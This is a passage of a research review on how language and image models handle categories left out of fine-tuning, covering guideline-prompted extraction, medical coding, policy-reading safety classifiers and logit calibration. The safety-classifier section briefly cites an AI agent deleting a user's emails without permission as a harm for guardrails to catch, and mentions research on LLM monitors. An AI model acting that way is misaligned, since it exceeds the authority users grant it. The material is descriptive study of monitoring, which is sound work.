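This doesn't mean training examples are useless, because "seen" here means only that another dataset used a similar label, often with a different definition. For example, "person" in the music dataset excludes musical artists, which contradicts what the model learned from news. The model has learned no conflicting definition for an unseen label such as "song". The seen group also includes "miscellaneous", which the models handled badly for a different reason. For the bank, redefining an old topic may therefore cause as much trouble as adding a new one.

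### Synthetic definitions and shuffled labels

Sainz and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models, so their results show the effect of the guidelines but not of fine-tuning itself. *GUIDEX* (De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, includes the untuned model. The researchers also wanted to avoid writing guidelines by hand, so they had a 70-billion-weight Llama model read about 10,000 educational web documents. For each one, the model wrote a summary, arranged the main facts in a structured form, invented suitable categories with definitions, and marked the matching phrases. The output was again Python, so a script could run it and remove entries that didn't fit their definitions. The resulting training set had 28,677 different labels. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this data, on human-labelled data like GoLLIE's, or on both,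 and tested it on seven new datasets.

| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.301 |
| Synthetic data only | 0.371 |
| Human-labelled data only | 0.628 |
| Synthetic data, then human-labelled data | 0.642 |

Fine-tuning on other people's categories more than doubled the untuned model's score. This is strong evidence that practice in applying definitions carries over to new definitions. Some of the gain must come from learning the output format, though, because the untuned model had no training in following instructions.

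Adding the synthetic data to the human-labelled data gave a gain of only 0.014, not much more than the spread between runs. Most of the improvement over GoLLIE's average of 0.580 on the same seven datasets came from repeating the recipe with a newer base model. The synthetic labels also overlap heavily with the test labels. In five of the seven test sets, over 90% of the label names appear in the synthetic data.

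The 0.642 average was the highest in the comparison by De La Fuente and colleagues. GLiNER-L, a specialised model with only 0.3 billion weights, reached 0.609, so size is not decisive. The only general-purpose systems in the comparison were two small open chat models and ChatGPT, which scored 0.475 in tests from 2023. We can therefore infer little from these results about how a leading model of 2026 would do with the same guidelines in its prompt, and it could well do better without any fine-tuning.

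Masking names was meant to make GoLLIE use the definitions. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025) went further in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* by making the names misleading. They fine-tuned SALMONN, a 13-billion-weight language model that also accepts speech, to judge the sentiment of recorded speech. In each training step they swapped the definitions among the labels, so that "neutral" might mean approval in one step and criticism in the next. The model could answer correctly only by following the definition in the current prompt.

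A further test used a different task with 18 new categories, the kinds of action in a conversation between a bank and its customers. With definitions but no examples in the prompt, the model failed in all three versions, with an F1 of 0.013 before tuning, 0.008 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.038 after fine-tuning with swapped labels. With five written examples in the prompt, the scores were 0.125, 0.193 and 0.470. Swapping the labels evidently taught the model to learn from examples much more than from definitions. It also led to worse results on the original sentiment task, where F1 without examples was 0.464, compared with 0.611 after ordinary fine-tuning. If these results carry over to text-only models, the method would suit a bank that can find a handful of messages about each new topic, but would be of little help to one that has only a definition.

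### Categories that a definition can't capture

Guidelines helped GoLLIE most on labels with ambiguous names and clear definitions. On film queries, F1 for "trailer" rose from zero without guidelines to 0.764 with them. On texts about artificial intelligence, F1 for "task" rose from 0.027 to 0.639 when the guidelines defined it as a research problem, while "miscellaneous" rose only from 0.011 to 0.052.

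The guideline for "miscellaneous" covers named entities that belong to no other category. To apply it, a model has to rule out every other category and then guess, with no help from the definition, which of the remaining entities the annotators thought worth marking. The same guideline worked better in literary texts, with an F1 of 0.308, possibly because the remaining entities there are more alike. Synthetic guidelines didn't solve the problem. De La Fuente and colleagues found that their extra data slightly lowered F1 on "miscellaneous", from 0.160 to 0.130 in music and from 0.232 to 0.208 in literature.

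*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) shows more clearly what examples add in such cases. The task is to sort reports of terrorist attacks into nine types, one of them "Unknown". Meher trained two small classifiers on about 170,000 labelled attacks, and gave several untuned models, including three commercial ones, only a prompt listing the nine types. The last column below is calculated from the published averages over all nine types.

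| Model | Fine-tuned? | F1 on "Unknown" | Average F1 on the other eight types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | yes | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Confli-mBERT | yes | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 0.09 | 0.54 |

For most types, the name alone was enough. Gemini 3 Flash matched the fine-tuned classifiers on bombings, and outside "Unknown" it did better on average than Confli-mBERT, probably because Confli-mBERT was poor at the three rarest types, such as hijackings, each of which had fewer than a thousand training examples. "Unknown" is different because its meaning depends on how vague a report had to be before the people who coded the database gave up on naming the type. The fine-tuned classifiers learned this from 6,485 training examples, so "Unknown" was a seen category for them, and their scores on it show the value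 of examples rather than transfer. Meher didn't test whether a written explanation of the coders' practice would have helped the untuned models, though it might have helped a lot.

Catch-all labels aren't the only difficult ones. Even a clear definition can fail when a broader, much more familiar label also applies. GoLLIE scored 0.058 on "scientist" because it kept labelling scientists as "person", even though the guidelines reserved "person" for everyone else. It also tended to label political parties as organizations, as its training data had done. Better training helped with "scientist", where De La Fuente and colleagues' model reached an F1 of 0.512 with synthetic guidelines, compared with 0.384 without them. Models can also lose points when a dataset's annotations don't follow its guidelines. GoLLIE marked years as a unit of time, as one dataset's guidelines required, but the annotators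 had not.

### Rare medical codes and the coding manual

Hospitals translate each patient's notes into codes for billing and statistics. The American version of the standard list has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. Most have few or no examples in any public dataset, but every code has an official description, a place in an alphabetical index and rules for its use. Medical coding is therefore an unusually good test of whether written definitions can replace examples.

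Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system that follows the steps of a human medical coder. A language model first extracts the phrases in the notes that might justify a code. A search retrieves ten terms from the alphabetical index for each phrase, and the model chooses the ones that fit. It then reads the rules for the relevant chapters of the manual and narrows down the candidates. Finally, it checks the remaining codes against each other, since some exclude others. The language model was not fine-tuned for medical coding. They compare the system with PLM-ICD, a fine-tuned classifier with an output for each code in its training data.

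| System | Codes to choose from | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, fine-tuned | about 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| PLM-ICD, fine-tuned | about 6,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 70B model with a plain list of codes | about 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Manual-reading system, 70B model | about 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Manual-reading system, 235B model | about 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Manual-reading system, 70B model | about 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

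The fine-tuned classifier scored highest on micro F1, which mostly reflects frequent codes, but it had the advantage of training on notes from the same hospital as the test notes. The largest manual-reading system scored highest on macro F1, which weights rare and common codes equally. Motzfeldt and colleagues describe this as the best performance to date on rare codes, but they infer it from the macro average and don't score rare codes separately. The 0.03 lead could also come from moderately common codes.

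Two other comparisons strengthen the case for the manual. With the same 70-billion-parameter model, following the manual raised macro F1 from 0.18 to 0.24. In a separate test of the step that narrows down the candidates, adding short descriptions to the bare codes raised accuracy, and adding the chapter rules raised it further. The rules helped most when there were many wrong candidates to reject.

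The last row of the table is closest to a coder's real job. When the 70-billion-weight system had to choose from the whole list of codes, its macro F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14. The classifier can't predict most of these codes because it has no outputs for them, but 0.14 is still far too low to be usable. Motzfeldt and colleagues recommend such systems only as assistants to human coders.

### Safety classifiers that read a policy

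Companies often run a second model, a classifier, alongside a chatbot to catch harmful requests and answers. The classifier may face kinds of harm that nobody anticipated when it was trained. What counts as harm also differs between products; for example, a game may allow insults that a school's homework helper should block. Some classifiers therefore take a written policy in the prompt, so each new rule is a category described in words.

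*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a general collection of harmful and harmless conversations, then tested it on two sets of policies outside that collection. One version gave its verdict directly, while another first wrote out its reasoning, which it had learned to do from a much larger model's explanations.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | DynaGuard | CoSA |
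|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Fine-tuned, direct verdict | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning first | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning first, only 500 examples | 0.870 | 0.860 |

*F1 for harmful content under new policies.*

The DynaGuard policies add prohibitions, such as a ban on giving tax or financial advice. Both fine-tuned versions scored about 0.13 higher than the untuned model, so training on one set of harms helped with another. Part of this gain is weaker evidence of transfer, because DynaGuard also covers general safety, which the training data covered too. General reasoning practice may help almost as much, since a version of the model with that practice but no safety training scored 0.849.

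The CoSA policies are harder for a fine-tuned classifier because they can allow content it was trained to forbid, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. On these policies, fine-tuning did not improve the direct classifier, but it improved the one that reasoned first by 0.06. A plausible explanation is that direct training teaches the model to link familiar kinds of content to a verdict, whereas writing out the reasons makes it consult the policy again. Training on 500 examples was enough to get most of the benefit.

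Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, ran a larger test, but they held out datasets rather than categories. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, combines nine existing datasets into 32,460 conversations with a common list of 15 kinds of harm, from hate speech to unauthorised actions by AI agents. They fine-tuned several safety classifiers on seven of the datasets and kept the other two to test them on unfamiliar sources.

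| Model | Untuned, familiar sources | Fine-tuned, familiar sources | Fine-tuned, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.039 | 0.688 | 0.289 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.266 | 0.705 | 0.192 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.408 | 0.697 | 0.245 |

*Macro F1 for naming the kind of harm.*

The untuned classifiers could often detect unsafe conversations but not name the right category. Llama Guard 3 8B separated safe from unsafe conversations with 70% accuracy, yet almost never gave the right category from the new list. Fine-tuning fixed this on the datasets used in training, but more than half of the improvement in naming categories disappeared on the two withheld datasets. Some of that drop may come from categories that hardly occur in the withheld datasets, which can distort a macro average. However, micro F1 also fell sharply, from 0.718 to 0.231 for Qwen3Guard.

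These failures are on new sources of conversations, not new kinds of harm. A classifier that often misses a familiar harm in text from a new source will probably do no better with a new kind of harm, but GuardZoo doesn't measure that. Mo and colleagues also don't report the untuned models' scores on the withheld sources, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning helped or hurt there.

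They attribute the difficulty to different harms needing different decision boundaries. An agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule about authority, although the text would not look toxic or criminal. To test this, the team trained one small specialist for each of five groups of harms and compared it with a single model of the same size trained on all five. The specialist for agents reached a macro F1 of 0.944, against 0.806 for the single model, and the one for physical harm reached 0.786, against 0.731. The single model was slightly better on non-violent misconduct, such as fraud, and at larger sizes it was also better on social risks. The explanation therefore seems right for agents but much less clear for ordinary content. A complete system of specialists, with a router that chooses which of them to use for each conversation, beat the best single model by less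 than 0.01 macro F1 on familiar sources.

Mo and colleagues also simulated the arrival of new threats by adding the five groups one at a time. When they kept fine-tuning a single model on each new group, it got worse at identifying the kind of harm. For their own system, they trained another specialist for each new group and updated the router with a fifth of the data from all groups so far. Both approaches used labelled examples of the new harms rather than written definitions.

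## Why do fine-tuned models keep answering with the categories they were trained on?

A model that recognised a category before fine-tuning often stops naming it afterwards if the fine-tuning data left it out. The model may have lost its knowledge of the category, or it may still have that knowledge but always score the trained categories higher. The cleanest experiments on this use image classifiers, which are trained with the same kind of loss as language models. There is much less evidence from language models.

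### What image classifiers lose

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, trained an image network on 65 kinds of everyday object in one style, such as photographs. They then fine-tuned it on 30 of the 65 in another style, such as clip art, and tested it on all 65 in the new style, with any of the 65 as a possible answer. Averaged over six pairs of styles, accuracy on the 35 categories left out of fine-tuning fell from about 66% before fine-tuning to 22% after. Accuracy over all 65 also fell, from 63.9% to 53.5%.

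A more realistic test used pictures from wildlife cameras. A camera at a new site photographs only the animals that happen to pass by, so its early pictures miss some species. The team fine-tuned a classifier on the early pictures from each of 21 sites and tested it on later ones. Accuracy on the species missing from the early pictures fell from 26.4% before fine-tuning to 1.9% after.

These errors can be dangerous. In a deliberately extreme case, Tu and colleagues chose six pairs of fungi, each with one toxic and one harmless species, and fine-tuned CLIP, the image-text model from the first section, on only the harmless ones. The share of toxic fungi that it labelled harmless rose from 46.7% to 96.7%. The team's improved training method reduced this only to 83.3%.

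They described the losses as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities. One of their results suggests that forgetting explains at most part of the losses. When they averaged the predictions of the tuned and untuned networks on the everyday objects, accuracy on unseen categories rose from 22% to 51% without retraining. Because the untuned network contributed to those predictions, this result doesn't show how much ability the tuned network had retained.

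### Splitting the prediction in two

Several of the same researchers tested that directly. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, used three groups of datasets:

- Office-Home, the 65 everyday objects in different styles
- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which contain artistic renditions of 200 categories and sketches of 1,000, for a network pretrained on photographs of the same categories
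- eight datasets from a collection called VTAB, including flowers, pets, textures and satellite pictures, for CLIP

In each case they fine-tuned all the weights on about half of the categories, chosen at random, and tested on all of them. The other categories were left out only during fine-tuning, and every network already had an output for each of them before it began. For CLIP, they made these outputs from the category names.

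Call the set of seen categories *S*, the set of unseen ones *U*, and the logit of category *c* for a picture *x* *z<sub>c</sub>*. For an unseen category, the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities splits into two factors:

$$p(c \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{u \in U} e^{z_u}}{\sum_{k \in S \cup U} e^{z_k}}}_{\text{seen or unseen?}} \times \underbrace{\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{u \in U} e^{z_u}}}_{\text{which unseen category?}}$$

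The group probability is the probability that the picture belongs to any unseen category. The within-group probability is the probability that it belongs to a particular unseen category, given that it belongs to one of them. Unseen-only accuracy depends only on the within-group probability, while all-candidates accuracy also requires the correct unseen category to score higher than every seen one.

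| Accuracy on unseen categories | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-candidates, before → after | 23.8% → 3.5% | 57.4% → 39.1% | 65.5% → 22.4% |
| Unseen-only, before → after | 27.1% → 46.6% | 64.6% → 68.9% | 71.5% → 73.7% |

*The unseen-only averages are calculated from the published results for each dataset.*

After fine-tuning, the networks almost stopped choosing unseen categories, but they generally got better at telling those categories apart. When only unseen categories were allowed as answers, accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 individual tests. It fell by at most about three points in the other three, which were on textures, flowers and pets.

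The team also checked the features, the numbers that a network computes for each picture before its last layer. They averaged the features of some held-out pictures from each category, then assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest average, without using the classification head. When all categories were possible answers, accuracy on unseen ones rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. The features had therefore not deteriorated on average, although heavier fine-tuning can damage them. The method needs labelled pictures of the unseen categories, so it can only diagnose the problem.

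The training rule explains why the unseen logits fall together. For one seen example with features *h* and correct category *y*, a step of size η changes the head's vector for category *c* by

$$\Delta w_c = -\eta\,\big(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\big)\,h$$

where the bracketed 1 equals one for the correct category and zero otherwise. An unseen category is never the correct one, so its vector always moves away from *h*. All the unseen vectors therefore move in the same direction, and nothing in the data pushes them apart from one another. Mai and colleagues observed this pattern in practice. The logits of unseen categories fell during training, but the correct one kept roughly the same lead over its closest unseen rival.

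The vectors of seen categories also grew longer, which raises those categories' logits. Giving all vectors the same length raised accuracy on unseen categories only from 3.5% to 3.8% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, and from 22% to 30% on Office-Home. Most of the bias therefore comes from the directions of the vectors.

### Adding a constant to the unseen logits

If fine-tuning has lowered all the unseen logits by about the same amount, adding that amount back should repair the predictions. This is logit calibration, which Chao and colleagues had proposed for zero-shot image classifiers in 2016. The model now chooses

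$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \; \big(z_c + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c \in U]\big)$$

The constant γ multiplies every unseen term in the earlier formula by *e*<sup>γ</sup>. This cancels out in the within-group probability, but it multiplies the odds of "unseen" against "seen" in the group probability by *e*<sup>γ</sup>. Calibration therefore changes only the group probability, which is the factor that fine-tuning damaged.

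For the bank's message about a dead mother, the logits were 4.0 for "login trouble", 3.1 and 2.2 for the other two seen topics, 3.6 for "bereavement", and 0.8 for the other unseen topic. The unseen group has a probability of 0.31, and "bereavement" has a probability of 0.94 within that group. Its overall probability is therefore 0.29, which ranks below "login trouble" at 0.44. Adding γ = 1 to the unseen logits raises the group's probability to 0.55, so "bereavement" gets 0.52 and "login trouble" gets 0.29. Any γ above 0.4 would have ranked "bereavement" first.

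The same constant can also cause mistakes. Suppose a customer can't log in with her late husband's password, and the logits are 4.3 for "login trouble" and 3.7 for "bereavement". The uncalibrated model correctly answers "login trouble", but with γ = 1 it answers "bereavement".

γ is hard to choose because the bank has no labelled messages on unseen topics. Mai and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate γ from the fine-tuning data alone.

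The *average logit gap* compares only the logits of wrong categories. Before fine-tuning, these were similar on average in the seen and unseen groups, so a difference afterwards indicates bias. For example, a training message about a lost card might have logits of 2.0 and 1.2 for the two wrong seen topics and 0.9 and 0.3 for the two unseen ones. The averages are 1.6 and 0.6, so the gap is 1.0. γ is the mean of this gap over all training examples.

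*Pseudo cross-validation* hides some of the seen categories to stand in for unseen ones, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and finds the constant that makes accuracy equal on the two groups. The team repeated this three times with different hidden categories, then applied the resulting constant to the model fine-tuned on all the available data. This method requires several extra training runs, while the average logit gap requires none.

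| Accuracy: seen / unseen | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.5% / 23.8% | 59.3% / 57.4% | 61.8% / 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned on half the categories | 81.3% / 3.5% | 86.4% / 39.1% | 88.3% / 22.4% |
| With average logit gap | 80.3% / 30.5% | 85.3% / 48.2% | 87.7% / 44.9% |
| With pseudo cross-validation | 60.1% / 54.0% | 47.1% / 67.8% | 82.3% / 63.1% |
| With the best constant for the test data | 73.6% / 47.6% | 75.6% / 62.8% | 79.1% / 66.9% |
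| Fine-tuned on all categories | 72.4% / 69.8% | 79.8% / 81.3% | 81.2% / 82.9% |

*All categories are allowed as answers. "Unseen" means left out of fine-tuning, except in the last row.*

The average logit gap barely lowers accuracy on seen categories but corrects only part of the bias, probably because it compensates for the *average* seen logit, while an unseen category's logit has to exceed the *highest* one. Pseudo cross-validation recovers far more accuracy on unseen categories but can overcorrect. On VTAB it lowered accuracy on seen categories from 86.4% to 47.1%, below that of the untuned model. Its trial models train on fewer categories than the final model, so their bias may be stronger and the resulting constant too large.

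The better method depends on how often inputs belong to unseen categories. About half of the categories in these tests were unseen. Based on the ImageNet figures, pseudo cross-validation raises overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of inputs belong to unseen categories, because accuracy rises by 50.5 points on those inputs and falls by 21.2 on the others. On VTAB the threshold is about 58%. For the average logit gap, the threshold is about 4% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S. A bank whose customers rarely write about untrained topics would therefore do better with a small constant, or none.

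The ImageNet figures seem inconsistent. All-candidates accuracy can't exceed unseen-only accuracy, even with calibration, yet the table gives 54.0% with pseudo cross-validation, and the published unseen-only results average 46.6%. Mai and colleagues probably used different lists of candidates for ImageNet-R, whose 200 categories are only a fifth of those the network can name. If they added the constant only to the 100 unseen categories in the test, it also helped to rule out hundreds of categories that never occurred there. The gain on ImageNet-R may then be partly an artefact. The main finding doesn't depend on it, because the figures for Office-Home and VTAB are consistent and show the same pattern.

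To compare models without choosing a constant, the team used the *seen-unseen curve*, also from Chao and colleagues. A model answers only with seen categories when γ is very negative, and only with unseen ones when γ is very large. Each value in between gives one accuracy on seen categories and one on unseen categories, and plotting these pairs produces the curve. The area under it would be 1 for a perfect classifier.

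| Area under the seen-unseen curve | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.083 | 0.444 | 0.499 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 0.317 | 0.553 | 0.618 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.632 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had the largest area in all three groups, even though its uncalibrated accuracy on unseen categories was by far the worst. A method designed to protect the unseen categories during training therefore gave a less accurate model than ordinary fine-tuning with the bias corrected afterwards.

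Calibration doesn't replace the missing examples. Even with the best possible calibration constant, accuracy over all categories was 60.8% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, compared with 71.1% for fine-tuning on all categories. The phone-behaviour result was the opposite, probably because these image datasets are far more balanced.

### How a step on one category moves another

It is easy to see why the head becomes biased, but less obvious why the features of unseen categories should improve when no example of them is in the data. Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a very simple network. Let its input be a list of numbers *x*, its features *h = Ax* for some matrix *A*, and its logits the products of *h* with the head's vectors. For a batch of *N* seen examples, let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of example *i*. One training step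 changes the matrix to

$$A' = A - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} g_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

Now take an unseen example *x* that played no part in this step. Its new features are

$$h' = A'x = h - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} (x_i \cdot x)\, g_i$$

The product *x<sub>i</sub> · x* measures how similar the two inputs are. The unseen example therefore moves in the same direction as the seen ones, and the most similar seen examples influence it most. If a zebra sketch has a similarity of 0.8 to a horse sketch and 0.1 to a truck sketch, and the two gradients are equally large, the horse sketch moves the zebra sketch eight times as far as the truck sketch does.

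Whether this helps depends on what is in the gradient. For the usual loss, a step moves the features of a seen example in the direction

$$-g_i = w_{y_i} - \sum_{c} p_c\, w_c$$

which is toward the vector of its own category and away from a weighted average of all of them. For a network pretrained on photographs, part of this movement corrects for the fact that the picture is a sketch. The zebra needs the same correction, so it benefits. Another part makes the picture look more like a horse to the network, which is harmful for a zebra. Over many different seen categories, the parts specific to each should largely cancel out while the correction for sketches accumulates.

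This last step is an inference, but an experiment by Tu and colleagues supports it. They trained several copies of the network in parallel, randomly leaving out a few of the seen categories for each copy, and averaged the results so that biases toward particular categories would cancel out. On the everyday objects, with the head frozen in both cases, accuracy on unseen categories was 54.0% with this method and 43.4% with ordinary training.

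The derivation covers a single step in a linear network, and Mai and colleagues call it preliminary. They also built a toy example with four categories, two of which were left out of training. The features of each untrained category moved with those of the most similar trained category, and all four categories stayed distinguishable.

The case for freezing the head, which Tu and colleagues had recommended, therefore seems weaker. Freezing it raises uncalibrated accuracy on unseen categories, because training can't lower their logits through the head. But on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S it reduced the area under the seen-unseen curve from 0.439 to 0.356, and accuracy with the nearest-average method from 50.5% to 36.3%. Mai and colleagues suspect that training with a frozen head lowers the unseen logits by distorting the features instead. If so, a biased head is less of a problem than distorted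 features, because a constant can correct the bias after training.

### When the repair fails

Choosing the seen categories at random makes transfer easier, because each unseen category then probably has a few relatives among them. Real training sets are often narrower. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on sketches of dogs, of mammals or of all animals and tested on the other categories as well, the area under the curve still improved, but by less than with random categories. The derivation suggests that this is because sketches of 118 kinds of dog have a lot in common besides being sketches, so the parts of the gradient that concern dogs don't cancel, and few of the examples resemble an unseen category such as a truck. Very small training sets also reduced the gain, especially on Office-Home.

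The optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes, also matters. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the result held over a wide range of settings. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight, did about as well at low learning rates but clearly worse with a badly chosen learning rate or weight decay. This is a concern for language models because most people fine-tune them with a variant of Adam.

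On the wildlife pictures, fine-tuning caused losses that adding a constant to the unseen categories' scores can't fully reverse. Unseen-only accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, and the area under the curve fell from 0.156 to 0.130. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the time gap between training and test pictures, since seasons and animal movements change what a camera records. A correction learned in fine-tuning helps with new inputs only if the same correction applies to them.

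A later experiment also found damage beyond the group probability. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, adapted CLIP to unlabelled pictures, giving it only some of the category names. They measured how often the model assigned a picture from an omitted category to any omitted category, right or wrong, which directly tests the choice between "seen" and "unseen". On pictures of textures, their method beat the best alternative by 5 percentage points on this measure and by 10 on naming the right omitted category. At least half of the 10-point improvement must therefore have come from telling the omitted categories apart. Unlike the other experiments, this one included pictures of the omitted categories in the training data, and the competing methods would have learned wrong labels for them. That could confuse a model about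 those categories in ways that leaving the pictures out would not.

### When a category is a string of tokens

Calibration would help a language model with a new classification head very little, even though such a model is the closest match to these image networks. The image networks began fine-tuning with a working output for every category, which a new head does not have. Adding a constant to the scores of unseen topics would therefore make the model choose them more often without making it better at choosing between them.

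A model that writes its answers does keep an output layer from pretraining. Its score for a label *c* with tokens *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on is

$$s_c = \sum_{t} \log p(c_t \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

Given a fixed list of labels, these scores can replace the logits. It follows algebraically that the split into group and within-group probabilities holds exactly and that adding γ to the unseen labels works as before. Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning lowers the scores of all unseen labels by a similar amount, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

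Fine-tuning affects unseen labels unequally, partly because some share words with the trained labels. Training on "lost card" teaches the model to begin answers with "lost", which also raises the score of the unseen label "lost passport" but does nothing for "bereavement". If fine-tuning lowers the score of "lost passport" by 1 overall and that of "bereavement" by 3, adding the same constant to both scores can't correct both. Labels also differ in length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompted models favour some labels because of their length, and that standard corrections handle this badly because they typically assume one token per label. It proposes calibrating the whole label instead.

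A model that generates freely may also discard an unseen label at the first token, before there is a complete score to correct. This happens in product recommenders that generate item codes. *Unifying Generative and Dense Retrieval for Sequential Recommendation* found that the correct unseen item was always less probable than the last item to make the shortlist. An earlier fix reserves a share of the shortlist for unseen items, but like choosing γ, this requires some idea of how common they will be.

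Tests of the same kind of recommender also provide evidence that the problem lies in the outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested their systems on new customers and new products. For one system with learned codes, the share of toy recommendations that included the right item fell from 8.0% to 6.0% for new customers and to 0.4% for new products. The model handled unfamiliar inputs reasonably well but almost never produced an unfamiliar answer. Performance should drop less for models that write category names, as it did for the recommenders that used titles.

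### What tests on text have found

Researchers who train systems to recognise what a customer wants have long known about this bias. *Exploring Description-Augmented Dataless Intent Classification* (2024) notes that it can greatly reduce accuracy on unseen types of request when the system must choose among both seen and unseen types. But few studies of text models have looked at where in the model the damage occurs.

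Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) came closest to answering this question in *Learn or Recall?*. They fine-tuned small language models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on a series of 15 tasks, each with new categories of user request. Accuracy fell from about 98% after the first task to about 10% after the last. A model that was perfect on the last task but never chose an earlier category would score about 7%, so these models had almost stopped choosing earlier categories. They then froze each model and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using examples from all 15 tasks. This classifier's accuracy was hardly lower after the last task than after the second.

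The models had therefore kept the information needed to recognise the old categories. Zheng and colleagues also found that logits were much higher for new categories than for old ones, as in the image networks. But the vectors of new categories were not longer than the others. The vectors of old categories had moved away from the positions where they worked best.

This is good evidence that a text model can keep its features while its answers collapse, but it doesn't test calibration. The new classifier learned from labelled examples of every category, which a model calibrated with one added constant would not have. The old categories also had examples in earlier tasks, so they weren't strictly unseen. The team traced the cause in models with a linear head, which has a single vector for each category, rather than in models that write out the category's name.

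Other studies of fine-tuned language models report this bias without separating its parts. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on LLM-based Node Classification Algorithms*, fine-tuned models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. With few labelled examples, the models that predicted labels directly gave some labels far too often and had low macro F1 scores. This shows that language models, like image networks, can produce biased outputs, but the cause in this study was a shortage of examples rather than missing categories.

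The experiments that did leave out categories can't settle this either. Min and colleagues removed one category at a time and found that their direct models never predicted it. With only one unseen category, accuracy is always 100% when the choices are limited to unseen categories, so that measure can't show whether the model still knew anything about the missing one. Meng and colleagues left out about 21 phone behaviours, enough for this test, but published only one accuracy figure for the group.

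Tests of bias correction from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging, but they used prompted models rather than fine-tuned ones. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined 45 cases in which a model had collapsed onto one of two labels. Nineteen involved ordinary language models (Llama 3 and Qwen3.5), and the rest involved diffusion language models. The most successful correction was batch calibration, a form of logit calibration that estimates its constant from unlabelled data. It computes how strongly the model prefers one label for each input, then subtracts the average preference over a batch of inputs. This restored a reasonable balance between the labels in all 45 cases, as expected, because subtracting the average tends to put about half of the inputs on each side. It also restored accuracy in 36 cases, which shows that the models could usually still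 distinguish the inputs.

The bank could use this idea, as it presumably has plenty of unlabelled messages. But batch calibration works best when the correct labels are about equally common. If only one message in a hundred concerned an unseen topic, evening out the scores would produce many false "bereavement" answers.

In *RBCorr* (2026), larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller or purely pretrained ones. Today's large models may therefore be less biased before fine-tuning than the small models in most of these experiments, but this is weak evidence of how much bias narrow fine-tuning would add.

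*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes models that kept giving their trained classification when the prompt asked for a different one. Later training on general instructions largely removed this failure. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise attributes some apparent forgetting to models relying less on the original instruction, while the ability remains. In such cases, the unseen label may score badly because the model is still doing its old task. A constant correction also can't fix this, because the size of the error would vary from one input to the next.

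There seems to be no published test that fine-tunes a language model on some categories, leaves out several others, and then calibrates the scores of the missing labels. The bank could easily run one by scoring all five topics for each message before and after fine-tuning, then comparing both kinds of accuracy on messages about the two topics it left out. If only all-candidates accuracy fell, and adding a constant to those topics' scores restored it, the explanation from image classifiers would also apply here. If unseen-only accuracy fell as well, fine-tuning would have caused damage that adding a constant can't repair.

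## Does fine-tuning erase what the model knew about other categories?

Raising the scores of unseen categories only helps if the model can still tell those categories apart. The image classifiers in the last section mostly could, but other experiments found losses that look more serious. Most of those experiments tested rare categories or unfamiliar styles of picture, so their results don't directly apply to categories with no training examples.

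### Full fine-tuning and rare categories

The best-known evidence of loss comes from work on a method called LIFT (lightweight fine-tuning). Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP on long-tailed image datasets in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*. Shi, Wei and Li (2025) fixed mistakes in the code, reran the experiments and added more comparisons in *LIFT+*. One of the datasets, ImageNet-LT, has about 116,000 training images in 1,000 categories, with 5 to 1,280 in each. Another, Places-LT, has 62,500 images of 365 kinds of place. The test sets were balanced across categories.

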